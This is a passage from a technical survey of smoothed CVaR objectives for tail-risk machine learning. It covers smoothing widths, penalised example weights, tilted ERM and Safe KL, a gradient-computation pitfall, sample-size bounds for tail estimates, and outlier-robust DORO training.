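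Soma and Yoshida's convergence rates still hold despite the error. They treat α as a constant, so an extra factor that depends only on α does not change how fast their bounds shrink as the data grow.

These limits can also be derived by adding random noise to the losses. The quadratic equals the average of max(s + Z, 0) when Z is spread evenly between −ε and ε, and the softplus is the same average when Z has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with longer tails than the normal distribution. Laguel and colleagues prove that smoothing by such averaging is equivalent to smoothing by a maximum over t. Smoothed CVaR is therefore the exact CVaR of losses with independent noise added. Because CVaR is subadditive, the noise raises it by at most the CVaR of the noise alone. The worst fraction α of the evenly spread noise runs from ε − 2αε to ε and averages ε(1 − α), the same limit as before.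 The softplus limit is larger because logistic noise has no maximum.

### When the gap changes the result

Like the shortfall of batch CVaR, the smoothing gap matters only if it differs between models. It can differ enough to reverse a comparison, because it is largest when the losses are equal and nearly disappears when the tail is well separated from the other losses.

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.5 on every example, and model B has a loss of 0.6 on 5% of examples and zero on the others. At α = 0.05, A has the lower CVaR, 0.5 against 0.6. With the softplus and ε = 0.1, the smoothed values are 0.897 for A and 0.641 for B, so training would select B. With the quadratic, they are 0.595 for A and 0.600 for B, so training would correctly select A.

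An exact minimiser of the smoothed objective has a true CVaR within ε · b(α)/α of the best possible. Its true CVaR is no higher than its smoothed value, which is at most the lowest possible CVaR plus the largest gap between the two objectives.

### Choosing the smoothing width

To guarantee a result within 0.01 of the lowest CVaR at α = 0.05, this tighter bound requires ε of about 0.0105 for the quadratic and about 0.0025 for the softplus. The fixed-τ bounds would have required 0.002 and 0.0007. At the widths from the tighter bound, the quadratic has a curvature of 48 and the softplus 99, so the quadratic gives the same guarantee with an easier objective. For either surrogate, halving ε halves the error bound but doubles the curvature.

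High curvature matters because it limits the step size. Take the earlier problem with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)² and α = 0.5, where gradient descent on the exact CVaR never settled with a step size of 0.1. With the quadratic hinge, and τ kept at its best value, the gradient near the minimum is (2 + 4/ε) · w. Each step therefore multiplies w by 0.8 − 0.4/ε:

- At ε = 1 the factor is 0.4, and w approaches zero quickly.
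- At ε = 0.25 it is −0.8, so w changes sign at each step but still shrinks.
- At ε = 0.1 it is −3.2, which pushes w away from zero, and gradient descent returns to the old alternation between 0.11 and −0.11.

Smoothing helps here only if ε is above 0.22. With a smaller ε, the hinge is still differentiable everywhere, but a step of this size skips over the smoothed part.

Laguel and colleagues observed the same limit on real data when they trained a logistic regression on the Australian credit dataset with L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates curvature from past gradients. L-BFGS failed to converge when minimizing the exact CVaR or a version with too little smoothing. With too much smoothing, the objective approached the average loss.

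The quadratic hinge shows exactly what wide smoothing does. Once ε is so large that every loss lies on the curved part, minimising over τ gives

smoothed CVaR = mean loss + (variance of the losses)/(4αε) + ε(1 − α).

The last term is a constant, so training minimises the mean plus a penalty on the variance, and the penalty shrinks as ε grows. In the ten-loss example at α = 0.2, the objective takes this form from ε = 1.125 upwards. It still penalises uneven losses but no longer focuses on the tail.

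The softplus needs a particularly narrow width when the tail is small, because there are so many easy examples. Suppose 99% of examples have a loss of zero, the other 1% have a loss of L, and α = 0.01. To keep 99% of the weight on the tail, L has to be about 14 times ε, so if L is 2, ε can be at most 0.14. With the quadratic, all the weight stays on the tail once L is at least 2ε. The softplus does have the advantage that examples below the threshold always keep some weight. Suppose ε = 0.1, α = 0.05, and τ drifts to 0.5 above the highest loss. The softplus still gives the example with that loss about 13% of its weight under ERM, whereas the exact hinge and the quadratic give no gradient for any example.

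Soma and Yoshida's theory sets ε by a formula that makes the proof work but is a poor guide to practice, because it can give very wide smoothing. For convex losses between 0 and 1, with G = 1, a permitted region of diameter 1, α = 0.05 and 50,000 examples, the formula gives ε = 0.20 for one pass over the data and ε = 0.024 for ten. At α = 0.01, it gives ε = 1.03 for one pass, which is wider than the whole range of the losses. For nonconvex losses, ε shrinks with the sixth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 64 times as much data.

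Sampling error gives a more useful lower limit on ε. Tarnopolskaya and Zhu advise against reducing ε once sampling error exceeds smoothing error. In their hedging problem, a width of 0.001 was adequate for every sample size from 1,000 to 10,000 scenarios, and below 10⁻⁷ the optimisation became unreliable with all the hinges. The appropriate width also depends on the scale of the losses. The lowest CVaR in their problem was about 0.02, so an ε that would be negligible for cross-entropy could have been large by comparison. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) recommends choosing ε by weighing the relative error it causes against the difficulty of the optimisation, which grows as ε approaches zero.

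## Smoothing the example weights, 2020 to 2026

In the weight form, the kink in the hinge corresponds to a jump in the example weights. When two losses swap places at the threshold, one example's weight passes to the other all at once. A penalty on uneven weights makes this change gradual.

### A penalty on uneven weights

Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui (2020), in *First-Order Optimization for Superquantile-Based Supervised Learning*, replaced CVaR with a penalised maximum:

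S = max over q of [q₁ℓ₁ + … + qₙℓₙ − ν · D(q)].

The weights obey the rules of the weight form, including the cap of 1/(αn). D(q) measures how far they are from the equal weights of ERM, and ν sets the strength of the penalty. Two choices of D are common:

- The KL divergence from equal weights, q₁ · log(nq₁) + … + qₙ · log(nqₙ).
- Half the squared distance from equal weights, ½ · [(q₁ − 1/n)² + … + (qₙ − 1/n)²].

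Both are zero at equal weights and positive elsewhere. Both are also strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at no less than a fixed rate in every direction. Strong convexity ensures that there is only one best set of weights and that it changes continuously with the losses. S therefore has a gradient everywhere if the per-example losses do.

The theorem also bounds the error:

CVaR − ν · max D ≤ S ≤ CVaR,

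where max D is the largest penalty that any permitted weights can incur. Subtracting a penalty cannot raise a maximum, which gives the right-hand side. The weights that attain CVaR are still permitted and lose at most ν · max D, which gives the left-hand side.

A convex function is largest at a corner of the permitted set. If αn is a whole number, every corner gives αn examples the full weight of 1/(αn) and the others nothing. The KL divergence there is log(αn/(αn)/α) = log(1/α), and half the squared distance is (1 − α)/(2αn). For 10,000 examples:

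| α | KL divergence | Half the squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.00020 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.00095 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00495 |

To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 at α = 0.05, ν can be up to 0.0033 with the KL penalty and 10.5 with the squared distance. The limit for the squared distance grows in proportion to n because the weights shrink as n grows. Keeping the same ν when moving from the full data set to minibatches of 32 therefore makes the smoothing about 300 times as strong. With the KL penalty, the limit does not depend on n. Software can differ by a further factor of two, since *Superquantile-based learning* (Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui, 2022) uses the squared distance without the factor of one half.

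The 2020 paper and *Superquantiles at Work* both state a gap of at most ν/2 for both penalties. This bound holds for half the squared distance but fails for the KL divergence when α is below about 0.61. In the ten-loss example at α = 0.2, with the KL penalty and ν = 0.1, S is 1.489, which is 0.161 below the CVaR of 1.650 and exceeds the stated maximum gap of 0.05.

| Penalty | ν | Weight on 2.10 | on 1.20 | on 0.60 | on 0.30 | on the other six | Weighted average loss | S |
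|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.650 | 1.650 |
| Squared distance | 2 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 1.590 | 1.270 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.649 | 1.489 |
| KL | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.229 | 0.069 | 0.038 | 0.164 | 1.401 | 1.040 |
| KL, no cap on weights | 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.121 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.087 | 1.729 | 1.103 |

In the third row the weights are almost exactly those of CVaR, although S is well below CVaR. The gap between S and CVaR affects training through how it varies between models. With a KL penalty, the gap is zero when all losses are equal and close to ν · log(1/α) when the tail losses are far above the rest.

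Levy and colleagues introduced the KL version in 2020 as KL-regularised CVaR. Its weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/ν) until they reach the cap, so easy examples always keep some weight. The squared-distance version can give them zero weight.

### Finding the weights

The penalised maximum has n unknowns, but a single number determines them all. For half the squared distance, Laguel and colleagues show that the best weight is

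qᵢ = (ℓᵢ − τ)/ν + 1/n,

raised to zero if it is negative and lowered to 1/(αn) if it is above the cap. The only task left is to find the threshold τ at which the weights add up to 1. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each example, compute the τ at which its weight leaves the cap, ℓᵢ − (ν/n)(1 − α)/α, and the τ at which it reaches zero, ℓᵢ + ν/n.
2. Sort these 2n values and find the two neighbours between which the total weight passes 1.
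3. The total weight is a straight line between these neighbours, so interpolate to find τ.
4. Insert τ in the formula for the weights.

In the ten-loss example with α = 0.2 and ν = 2, the total weight is 1.10 at τ = 0.50 and 0.80 at τ = 0.80. No value from step 1 lies between these two τ values, so interpolating between them gives τ = 0.60. The three largest losses then get weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

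With the KL penalty, the algorithm searches for k, the number of examples whose weights are at the cap. These are the examples with the k largest losses, and the others share the remaining weight of 1 − k/(αn) in proportion to exp(ℓᵢ/ν). The correct k is the smallest one that leaves no other example above the cap. For ν = 0.5, exponential weights without a cap would give the example with the largest loss a weight of 0.735. The algorithm lowers this to 0.5 and divides the remaining 0.5 among the other nine examples, the largest of whose weights is 0.229. The formula printed in *Superquantiles at Work* has an inequality the wrong way round, so code that follows it would cap the examples with the smallest losses.

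Finding the weights takes little time compared with computing the losses. Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui report that it takes on the order of n operations, the same as finding a quantile, although a plain sort takes slightly more. The more serious problem is that the weights depend on every loss in the data set. Laguel and colleagues therefore returned to methods that process all the data at each step, such as L-BFGS, and published them in the Python package SPQR. Computing the weights within each minibatch instead brings back the downward bias of batch CVaR.

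### Why smoothing the weights also smooths the hinge

Laguel and colleagues proved that a penalty on the weights and a smooth hinge are two descriptions of one objective, if the penalty is a sum of separate terms d(qᵢ). The proof removes the rule that the weights add up to 1 and charges a price τ for each unit of weight instead. The problem then splits into one small problem per example:

τ + sum over i of max over qᵢ of [qᵢ(ℓᵢ − τ) − ν · d(qᵢ)], with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn).

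This expression is at least S for every τ and equals S when τ makes the chosen weights add up to 1, so S is its minimum over τ. Without the penalty, each inner maximum is max(ℓᵢ − τ, 0)/(αn), and the expression is the threshold form. The penalty replaces the hinge max(ℓᵢ − τ, 0) in each term with a smooth hinge.

| Penalty on the weights | Matching hinge |
|---|---|
| Half the squared distance | Piecewise quadratic, with ε = ν/(2αn) |
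| Binary entropy (below) | Softplus |
| KL divergence | Exponential below the threshold, a straight line above it |

The binary entropy is the bonus H(t) from the softplus derivation, and its negative serves as the penalty.

The quadratic hinge gives a value above CVaR, and the penalised maximum S gives one below it. When ε = ν/(2αn), the quadratic-hinge value exceeds S by the constant ε(1 − α). In the ten-loss example, ε = 0.5 corresponds to ν = 2, and the values are 1.670 for the quadratic hinge and 1.270 for the penalised maximum. Since the constant does not depend on the model, both objectives rank models identically and have the same gradient.

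The choice of penalty affects the ranking of models. Model A from earlier has a loss of 0.5 on every example, and model B has a loss of 0.6 on 5% of examples and zero on the rest. At α = 0.05, a KL penalty with ν = 0.1 gives 0.500 for A and 0.305 for B, so training would select B despite its higher CVaR. With the matching squared-distance penalty, training would select A, as with the quadratic hinge.

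Laguel and colleagues also considered adding random noise to all n losses and averaging the resulting CVaR. They rejected this because the average usually has no formula and its gradient can change at a rate that grows with √n. With the penalised maximum, that rate does not grow with n, so the safe step size need not shrink as the data set grows.

### Without the cap: tilted ERM and entropic value-at-risk

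The KL penalty alone already discourages large weights, so one can drop the cap. The best weights are then proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/ν) for every example, and the penalised maximum becomes

L = ν · log[(exp(ℓ₁/ν) + … + exp(ℓₙ/ν))/n].

This is the log-sum-exp function, up to scaling and a constant. It is also the tilted loss from Holland's analysis, with γ = 1/ν, and Li and colleagues call training on it tilted ERM. L approaches the mean loss as ν grows and the largest loss as ν shrinks towards zero. The penalty strength ν therefore replaces the tail fraction in setting how much the objective emphasizes the largest losses.

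The cap limited the influence of any single extreme example on training. If one of 10,000 examples is mislabelled and has a loss of 10, while the rest have a loss of zero, tilted ERM with ν = 0.5 puts 99.998% of the weight on that example. A cap at α = 0.05 limits its weight to 0.2%.

Log-sum-exp also yields an upper bound on CVaR. Removing the cap can only raise the maximum, so L is at least as large as S, and S is at most ν · log(1/α) below CVaR. For every ν, therefore,

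CVaR ≤ L + ν · log(1/α).

Entropic value-at-risk is the minimum of the right-hand side over ν. In the ten-loss example at α = 0.2, the minimum is 1.89, at ν ≈ 0.41, which is between the CVaR of 1.65 and the largest loss of 2.10.

Entropic value-at-risk can also be written as the largest weighted average loss over weights whose KL divergence from equal weights is at most log(1/α). These include all the weights that CVaR permits and some that exceed CVaR's cap on each weight. Entropic value-at-risk is therefore DRO over a KL ball, which Hu and colleagues used in the experiments where DRO raised the test error. Their radius of 0.5 corresponds to α = 0.61, so they trained those classifiers with a mild emphasis on the tail.

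### Safe KL, a family that contains both

Log-sum-exp gives biased estimates on minibatches because it takes the logarithm after averaging. If 10% of examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, then with ν = 0.2, L is 0.55 over the whole data set but averages only 0.40 over random batches of ten. Dropping the logarithm and minimising the mean of exp(ℓᵢ/ν) removes this bias, but the exponentials vary widely in size. With ν = 0.01, a loss of 0.89 is enough to cause overflow in single precision.

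Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, changed the penalty instead. Let t = nqᵢ be an example's weight relative to its weight under ERM. Their Safe KL divergence is the average over all examples of

f(t) = t · log t + 1 + ((1 − αt)/α) · log(1 − αt), for t between 0 and 1/α.

They write ρ for α. The term with 1 − αt makes f infinitely steep at t = 1/α, so the weights approach the cap but never reach it. In threshold form, the penalised maximum is

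S = min over τ of τ − ν + (ν/(αn)) · [log(1 + α · exp((ℓ₁ − τ)/ν)) + … + log(1 + α · exp((ℓₙ − τ)/ν))].

The logarithms are now inside the sum, and each depends on one example, so a minibatch of any size gives unbiased estimates of this objective's gradients in w and τ.

Shifting τ by ν · log(1/α) turns the formula into the softplus-smoothed CVaR with ε = ν, minus the constant ν(1 + log(1/α)). At a fixed α, Safe KL training is therefore the method that Soma and Yoshida proposed in 2020, and Gladin and colleagues acknowledge that the function is the same. S approaches CVaR as ν shrinks towards zero with α fixed. Gladin and colleagues add the limit in which α shrinks towards zero with ν fixed, where the cap disappears and S rises to log-sum-exp.

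They prove bounds at both ends. Relative to CVaR,

CVaR − ν(1 + log(1/α)) ≤ S ≤ CVaR + ν(1/α − 1 − log(1/α)).

The upper bound is very loose. At α = 0.05, it allows S to be 16ν above CVaR, but S can never exceed CVaR at all, because the Safe KL divergence is never negative. Relative to log-sum-exp, if no loss exceeds M and α is below exp((L − M)/ν),

L − αν · exp((M − L)/ν) ≤ S ≤ L.

For the ten losses with ν = 0.5 and α = 0.01, this places S within 0.037 of L.

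A smaller α brings the objective closer to log-sum-exp but loosens the cap on the weights, which makes training harder. For convex losses, Gladin and colleagues bound the error after N steps by the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/(α√N) and the other to α. The bound shrinks fastest when α is proportional to N^(-1/4), and it then shrinks at that same rate. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many if α could stay fixed.

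### What the Safe KL experiments found

The experiments on DRO used log-sum-exp as the target, so they test Safe KL as a substitute for tilted ERM, not for CVaR. Gladin and colleagues first fitted linear regressions to 20,640 California house-price records. They compared Safe KL with the batch method of Levy and colleagues, which applies exponential weights within each minibatch. The two did about equally well with batches of 1,000, but Safe KL typically reached a lower objective value with batches of 10 or 100, as expected from the bias of batch log-sum-exp. An α of 0.001 worked best, since 0.1 left a visible gap and 0.00001 slowed training.

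They then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with a quarter of the labels corrupted. The adversary could alter the images as well as reweight them, at a cost for each alteration. The baseline minimised the mean of the exponentials. The table shows the final log-sum-exp objective at the middle of three alteration costs, where lower is better within a row:

| ν | Mean of exponentials | Safe KL, α = 1 | Safe KL, α = 0.01 |
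|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.78 | 5.23 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Safe KL with α = 0.01 beat the baseline in eight of the nine combinations of ν and alteration cost. In the plotted run, it could use a learning rate of 0.01, while the baseline diverged at 0.001 and needed 0.0001. At α = 1, the cap allows only equal weights, so the method is in effect ERM. This setting failed at ν = 0.2, where log-sum-exp is far from the mean, and did well at ν = 5, where the two are close.

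A lower objective did not always make a better classifier. With 85% of the labels corrupted, the results on the test set were mixed:

| | Mean of exponentials | Safe KL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41% | 34% |
| Accuracy on the worst class | 3% | 7% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| AUC on the worst class | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Gladin and colleagues used the test data to choose the best setting for each figure separately, so all the figures are optimistic. On their worst class, both methods still scored below the 10% that random guessing would achieve. Label noise this heavy is a hard test for any objective that emphasises large losses.

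### A current use: predictions that feed a decision

In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) apply smoothed weights to models whose predictions feed an optimiser. A model might predict travel times, and the optimiser might use them to pick a route. The regret is how much longer this route takes than the best route in hindsight. This regret changes only when the chosen route changes, so they train on SPO+, an existing surrogate loss that is never below the regret.

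They smooth the CVaR of these losses with the binary entropy, which makes their objective the softplus-smoothed CVaR. They derive the same bound on its error, ε · H(α)/α. Each training step computes the losses in a minibatch, takes their (1−α)-quantile as τ, and multiplies each example's gradient by a sigmoid of how far its loss is above τ. Solving for the exact τ in each batch gave nearly the same results as using the quantile.

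To test the method, they built data in which the best decision on average differs from the best decision in the tail. Some roads, for instance, cost a tenth of the normal amount 80% of the time and three times the normal amount otherwise. They trained on 800 cases and measured the CVaR of the regret at α = 0.1 on 1,000 new ones, averaged over five runs:

| Problem | Squared prediction error | SPO+ | Reweighted SPO+ |
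|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Shortest path | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
| Knapsack | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |

Reweighting more than halved the tail regret of SPO+ on two of the problems. Ordinary training on squared error also did far better than SPO+ there, so much of the gain comes from correcting a weakness of SPO+. On the shortest-path problem, reweighted SPO+ beat squared error by less than the variation between runs. Reweighting made no difference on the standard versions of the three problems, where the same decisions are good for both the average and the tail. Tuning on those versions mostly selected wide smoothing, which gives nearly equal weights. On a scheduling problem with electricity prices, modified to have rare extremes, reweighting cut the tail regret of SPO+ by 3% to 5%.

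### The gradient trap

Smoothed weights invite a programming mistake. The gradient of the penalised maximum is

q₁ · (gradient of ℓ₁) + … + qₙ · (gradient of ℓₙ),

with the best weights treated as constants, even though they depend on the losses. Mandi and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. The weights are already at the maximum, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on S, and only the direct effect of the losses remains.

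If a programmer instead computes the weights, forms the weighted average loss and applies automatic differentiation, the software also differentiates the weights, because they depend on the losses. This adds a term for how the weights change. The result is the gradient of S + ν · D(q) rather than of S, because the weighted average leaves out the penalty.

The difference can be drastic. With exponential weights and no cap, the mistaken gradient multiplies each example's weight by

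1 + (ℓᵢ − weighted average loss)/ν.

This factor is negative for every loss more than ν below the weighted average. In the ten-loss example with ν = 0.5, the weighted average is 1.729, so the factor is negative for every loss below 1.229. The worst example gets a weight of 1.28 instead of 0.735, and the other nine get negative weights. Gradient descent would then push toward a higher loss on those nine.

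Sigmoid weights with a fixed τ also fail if the program differentiates through them. An example exactly at the threshold should get half the weight of one far above it, but it gets a weight of ½ + τ/(4ε). For τ = 0.91 and ε = 0.1, that is 2.8, nearly three times the weight of the worst examples. The mistake doesn't show up with exact CVaR, because its weights stay constant until two losses swap places at the threshold. Adding smoothing can therefore break a program that worked without it.

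The two functions are easy to confuse. Mandi and colleagues present the weighted sum of losses as the smooth surrogate, but the gradient they give is that of the penalised maximum. Their algorithm is correct because it holds the weights constant, which can be done in PyTorch, the software they used, by calling `detach()` on the weights. Writing the objective in threshold form with a smooth hinge avoids the problem, since ordinary differentiation in w and τ then gives the right gradient.

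## How much data the tail needs, 2020 to 2026

All the objectives so far measure a classifier on its training examples, but users care about new inputs. A training set gives a much less precise estimate of the tail average than of the mean. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.01, the tail contains 100 examples, and the other 9,900 affect CVaR only by staying below the threshold.

### The effective sample size

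For a fixed classifier, suppose the tail losses exceed the threshold τ by μ on average, with standard deviation s. The standard error of a CVaR estimate from n independent examples is then about

√(s² + (1−α)μ²) / √(αn).

The s² term comes from variation in the tail losses, and the μ² term comes from variation in the number of tail examples from sample to sample. The standard error has √(αn) in the denominator for CVaR and √n for the mean loss, so the effective sample size for CVaR is αn.

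Suppose the losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The excess over any threshold then also has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which gives:

| α | True CVaR | Standard error with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 1.00 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 0.044 | 190,000 |
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.062 | 390,000 |
| 0.01 | 5.61 | 0.141 | 1,990,000 |

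*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) calls αn the effective tail sample size. It proves that if all losses lie between 0 and B, the error of the estimate is, with high probability, at most a constant times B/√(αn), and that no estimator has a better rate for all such losses.

His proof of the lower bound compares losses that are either 0 or B. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 on 0.5% of inputs, another on 0.6%, and both have a loss of 0 elsewhere. At α = 0.01 their CVaRs are 0.5 and 0.6, so an error of 0.001 in the estimated failure rate becomes an error of 0.1 in CVaR. In 10,000 examples the expected numbers of failures are 50 and 60, but each count has a standard deviation of 7 to 8, so the worse model can easily look better.

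### Bounds for bounded losses

Training compares many models and picks one with a low training CVaR, which may be low partly by luck. A generalisation bound therefore limits the gap between training CVaR and true CVaR for all candidate models at once. For K candidates with losses between 0 and B, Mansouri bounds the expected largest gap by a constant times

B · √(log(2K)/(αn)),

and shows that this rate, too, is the best possible. Going from one candidate to 1,000 multiplies the bound by 3.3.

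Curi and colleagues, who proposed ADA-CVaR, had given a weaker bound. For losses between 0 and 1, with 95% probability, they limit the gap to

(1/α) · √(log(40K)/n).

Here α is outside the square root, so the effective sample size is α²n, which is 1 for 10,000 examples at α = 0.01. Even for a single model, the bound is then 1.92, although no loss can exceed 1. The bound comes from two inequalities that Brown proved in 2007, only one of which depends on α²n. The other limits how far the true CVaR can exceed the training CVaR, which is usually the more worrying direction. It gives √(5 · log(120K)/(αn)), or 0.49 for the same case.

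Soma and Yoshida bound what their algorithm achieves instead of the gap for every candidate. They assume convex losses between 0 and 1, gradients of at most G and a permitted region of diameter D. After one pass over the data, the expected CVaR on new data exceeds the lowest possible by at most

(1/α) · √((G² + (1−α)²)(D² + 1)/n)

for small α. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. With G = D = 1 and 10,000 examples, it is 0.39 at α = 0.05 and 1.99 at α = 0.01. The factor 1/α comes from assuming that every step could have the largest possible gradient, although few steps do. For smooth losses and enough passes, repeated passes raise the bound by a factor of at most 2.9.

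Their theorem for minibatches of size b replaces √n with √(bn) and cannot be right as stated. It implies that larger batches drawn from the same n examples could substitute for new data without limit. The proof divides the largest possible gradient by √b, but averaging over a batch reduces only the gradient's noise, not its largest possible size.

For nonconvex losses, Soma and Yoshida's guarantee has terms that shrink like n^(-1/4) and n^(-1/6). Cutting the n^(-1/6) term to a tenth of its size takes a million times as much data. The guarantee also covers less than the one for convex losses, because it only bounds the gap between the threshold form at the returned w and τ and the CVaR of that same w. An untrained network with τ set to its VaR would have a gap of zero, so the theorem does not show that the network performs well.

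### Heavy tails and dependent examples

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the bounds above apply to it only if a programmer caps the loss or restricts the model. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, replace the cap with a weaker condition, that the average of ℓ^(1+λ) is at most M for some λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the losses have a finite variance. Smaller values of λ permit heavier tails, in which the variance can be infinite. For K candidates, the CVaR of the model with the lowest training CVaR exceeds the best by at most a constant times

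(1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · (log(K)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)),

apart from a term for the chosen level of confidence. Halving this bound takes four times as much data at λ = 1, eight times as much at λ = ½ and 32 times as much at λ = ¼. Mulumudi and colleagues prove a matching lower limit, so no method can have a better rate under this condition alone.

The factor 1/α is consistent with the αn rule. If the average of ℓ^(1+λ) over all examples is M, its average within the tail can be as large as M/α. Substituting M/α for M and αn for n in the usual bound for a mean gives the formula above. If losses are bounded by B, the same bound applies in the tail, so the αn rule holds without this extra penalty.

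The next table leaves out constants and the terms for the number of models, and sets B and M to 1. For bounded losses, a value of 1 or more would mean that the data provide no guarantee.

| Condition on the losses | Rate | n = 10,000, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 1/√(αn) | 0.10 |
| Finite variance (λ = 1) | 1/(α√n) | 1.0 |
| Possibly infinite variance (λ = ½) | 1/(αn^(1/3)) | 4.6 |
| Finite variance, dependent examples | 1/(α√(n/log n)) | 3.0 |

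The last row covers data in which neighbouring examples resemble each other, such as successive payments by one customer. Mulumudi and colleagues assume that the distribution does not change over time and that the dependence between two examples fades exponentially with the gap between them. Under these assumptions, the effective sample size is n/log n rather than n, and they give a lower limit with the same factor. Up to constants, 10,000 dependent examples are equivalent to about 1,090 independent ones, which leaves 11 in the tail at α = 0.01.

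They also show that estimating the threshold adds only a smaller, second-order error to CVaR if enough losses lie near the threshold. If almost none do, the threshold can jump after a tiny change in the data. In the ten-loss example at α = 0.2, every τ from 0.60 to 1.20 was optimal, so a slight change in α or the data could move the optimal τ from one end of that range to the other.

A single example can even change which model has the lower empirical CVaR. Mulumudi and colleagues construct two models with heavy-tailed losses for which the probability of this falls only as a power of the sample size n. ERM has a similar weakness, although they present it as one that ERM does not have, because one loss of size n raises a mean of n losses by 1. A loss of size αn is enough to raise CVaR by the same amount, and losses of that size are more common.

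### Why no method escapes the limit

The bounds don't rule out a better method that learns more from the 9,900 easy examples. Mansouri shows that no method can do so in general, by embedding an ordinary learning problem in a CVaR problem.

Take any problem in which the aim is a low average loss, with losses of at least zero. Build a new data set in which each record is informative with probability α and blank otherwise. An informative record is an ordinary example with its ordinary loss. A blank record has a loss of zero whatever the model does. If A is a model's average loss on the ordinary problem, its CVaR on the new one is also A. The threshold form shows why:

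- At τ = 0, the average excess is αA, because only a fraction α of the records have any loss. Dividing by α gives A.
- At a positive τ, the blank records contribute nothing, and the threshold form equals the average of the larger of τ and the ordinary loss. This is at least A.
- At a negative τ, every record exceeds the threshold, and the threshold form equals A + |τ|(1−α)/α, which is more than A.

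The minimum over τ is therefore A. Minimising CVaR on the new data is the same as minimising the average loss on the old data, but only about αn of the n records are informative.

Suppose a method could learn as well from 10,000 records at α = 0.01 as an ordinary learner does from 10,000 examples. Someone with only 400 ordinary examples could then build 10,000 records by flipping a biased coin for each one, using an ordinary example with probability 1% and a blank otherwise. About 100 records would need an example, with a standard deviation of 10, so 400 would practically always be enough. Running the method on these records would solve the ordinary problem far better than 400 examples allow, so no such method can exist. Mansouri's theorem is the precise version of this argument. A CVaR learner with n records can do no better in the worst case than the best ordinary learner with 4αn examples,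 apart from an error that shrinks exponentially in αn.

He uses the theorem mainly to show that differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, adds error that also depends on αn instead of n.

The limit applies to methods that must work for every distribution. In real data, a network may learn features from easy examples that help on the hard ones. Assumptions about the distribution can also help. If an analyst knew that the losses in the earlier table were exponential, they could estimate CVaR at α = 0.01 as the sample mean times 5.61. The standard error would fall from 0.141 to 0.056, a reduction that would otherwise take a sample more than six times as large. If the losses were not exponential, the estimate could be far off however much data there was.

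### Wrong labels in the tail

A small tail is also easy to contaminate. Replacing one of n records can change CVaR by up to B/(αn), which is 1/α times the most it can change the mean. Mislabelled examples are especially likely to fall in the tail.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 payments (2%) have the wrong label and α = 5%, so the tail holds 500 payments. If the classifier confidently predicts the correct labels for those 200, they all enter the tail and make up 40% of the payments in the objective.

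Suppose also that the payments are easy to tell apart, and let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the true class of each. The loss is −log(1−p) on the mislabelled payments and −log(p) on the others. For p above 0.5, CVaR is

0.4 · (−log(1−p)) + 0.6 · (−log(p)),

which is smallest at p = 0.6. ERM would choose p = 0.98. On new payments with correct labels, the CVaR-trained classifier has a loss of 0.51 on every one, against 0.02 for ERM. It is worse even by the measure it was trained on, because with correct labels its true CVaR is 0.51 as well. As with the indistinguishable frauds, the best p falls to 0.5 once α is at most twice the share of wrong labels, here 4%.

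### DORO: discard first, then average

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, a separate work from their paper on boosting, drop the most extreme losses before they average the tail. The user chooses r, the fraction to discard. At each training step, the algorithm:

1. draws a minibatch and computes its losses;
2. sorts them and drops the largest, a fraction r of the batch, rounded down to a whole number;
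3. finds the τ that minimises the threshold form on the remaining losses;
4. takes a gradient step on that objective.

In the ten-loss example, setting r = 10% removes the largest loss, 2.10. With α = 0.2, the tail of the remaining nine contains 1.8 losses, and their average is (1.20 + 0.8 · 0.60)/1.8 = 0.93, compared with a CVaR of 1.65 for all ten.

In the example with 2% wrong labels, discarding the right amount removes the damage entirely:

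| Objective | Best p | Loss on correctly labelled payments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| DORO, α = 5%, r = 1% | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| DORO, α = 5%, r = 2% | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |

Zhai and colleagues advise setting r no lower than the true share of outliers, which users generally do not know. Even when r equals that share, small batches can keep some outliers. If both are 2%, the method drops nothing from a batch of 32, because 0.64 rounds down to zero. It drops two examples from a batch of 128, but 47% of such batches contain three or more wrong labels.

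Zhai and colleagues tested the idea on COMPAS, with 5,049 training examples and a two-layer network. They compared ERM with CVaR and with a DRO objective based on the χ² divergence, measuring accuracy overall and on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. On the original data, both robust methods had lower accuracy than ERM on both measures, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. Because their losses fell steadily, Zhai and colleagues concluded that the optimiser had not caused these problems.

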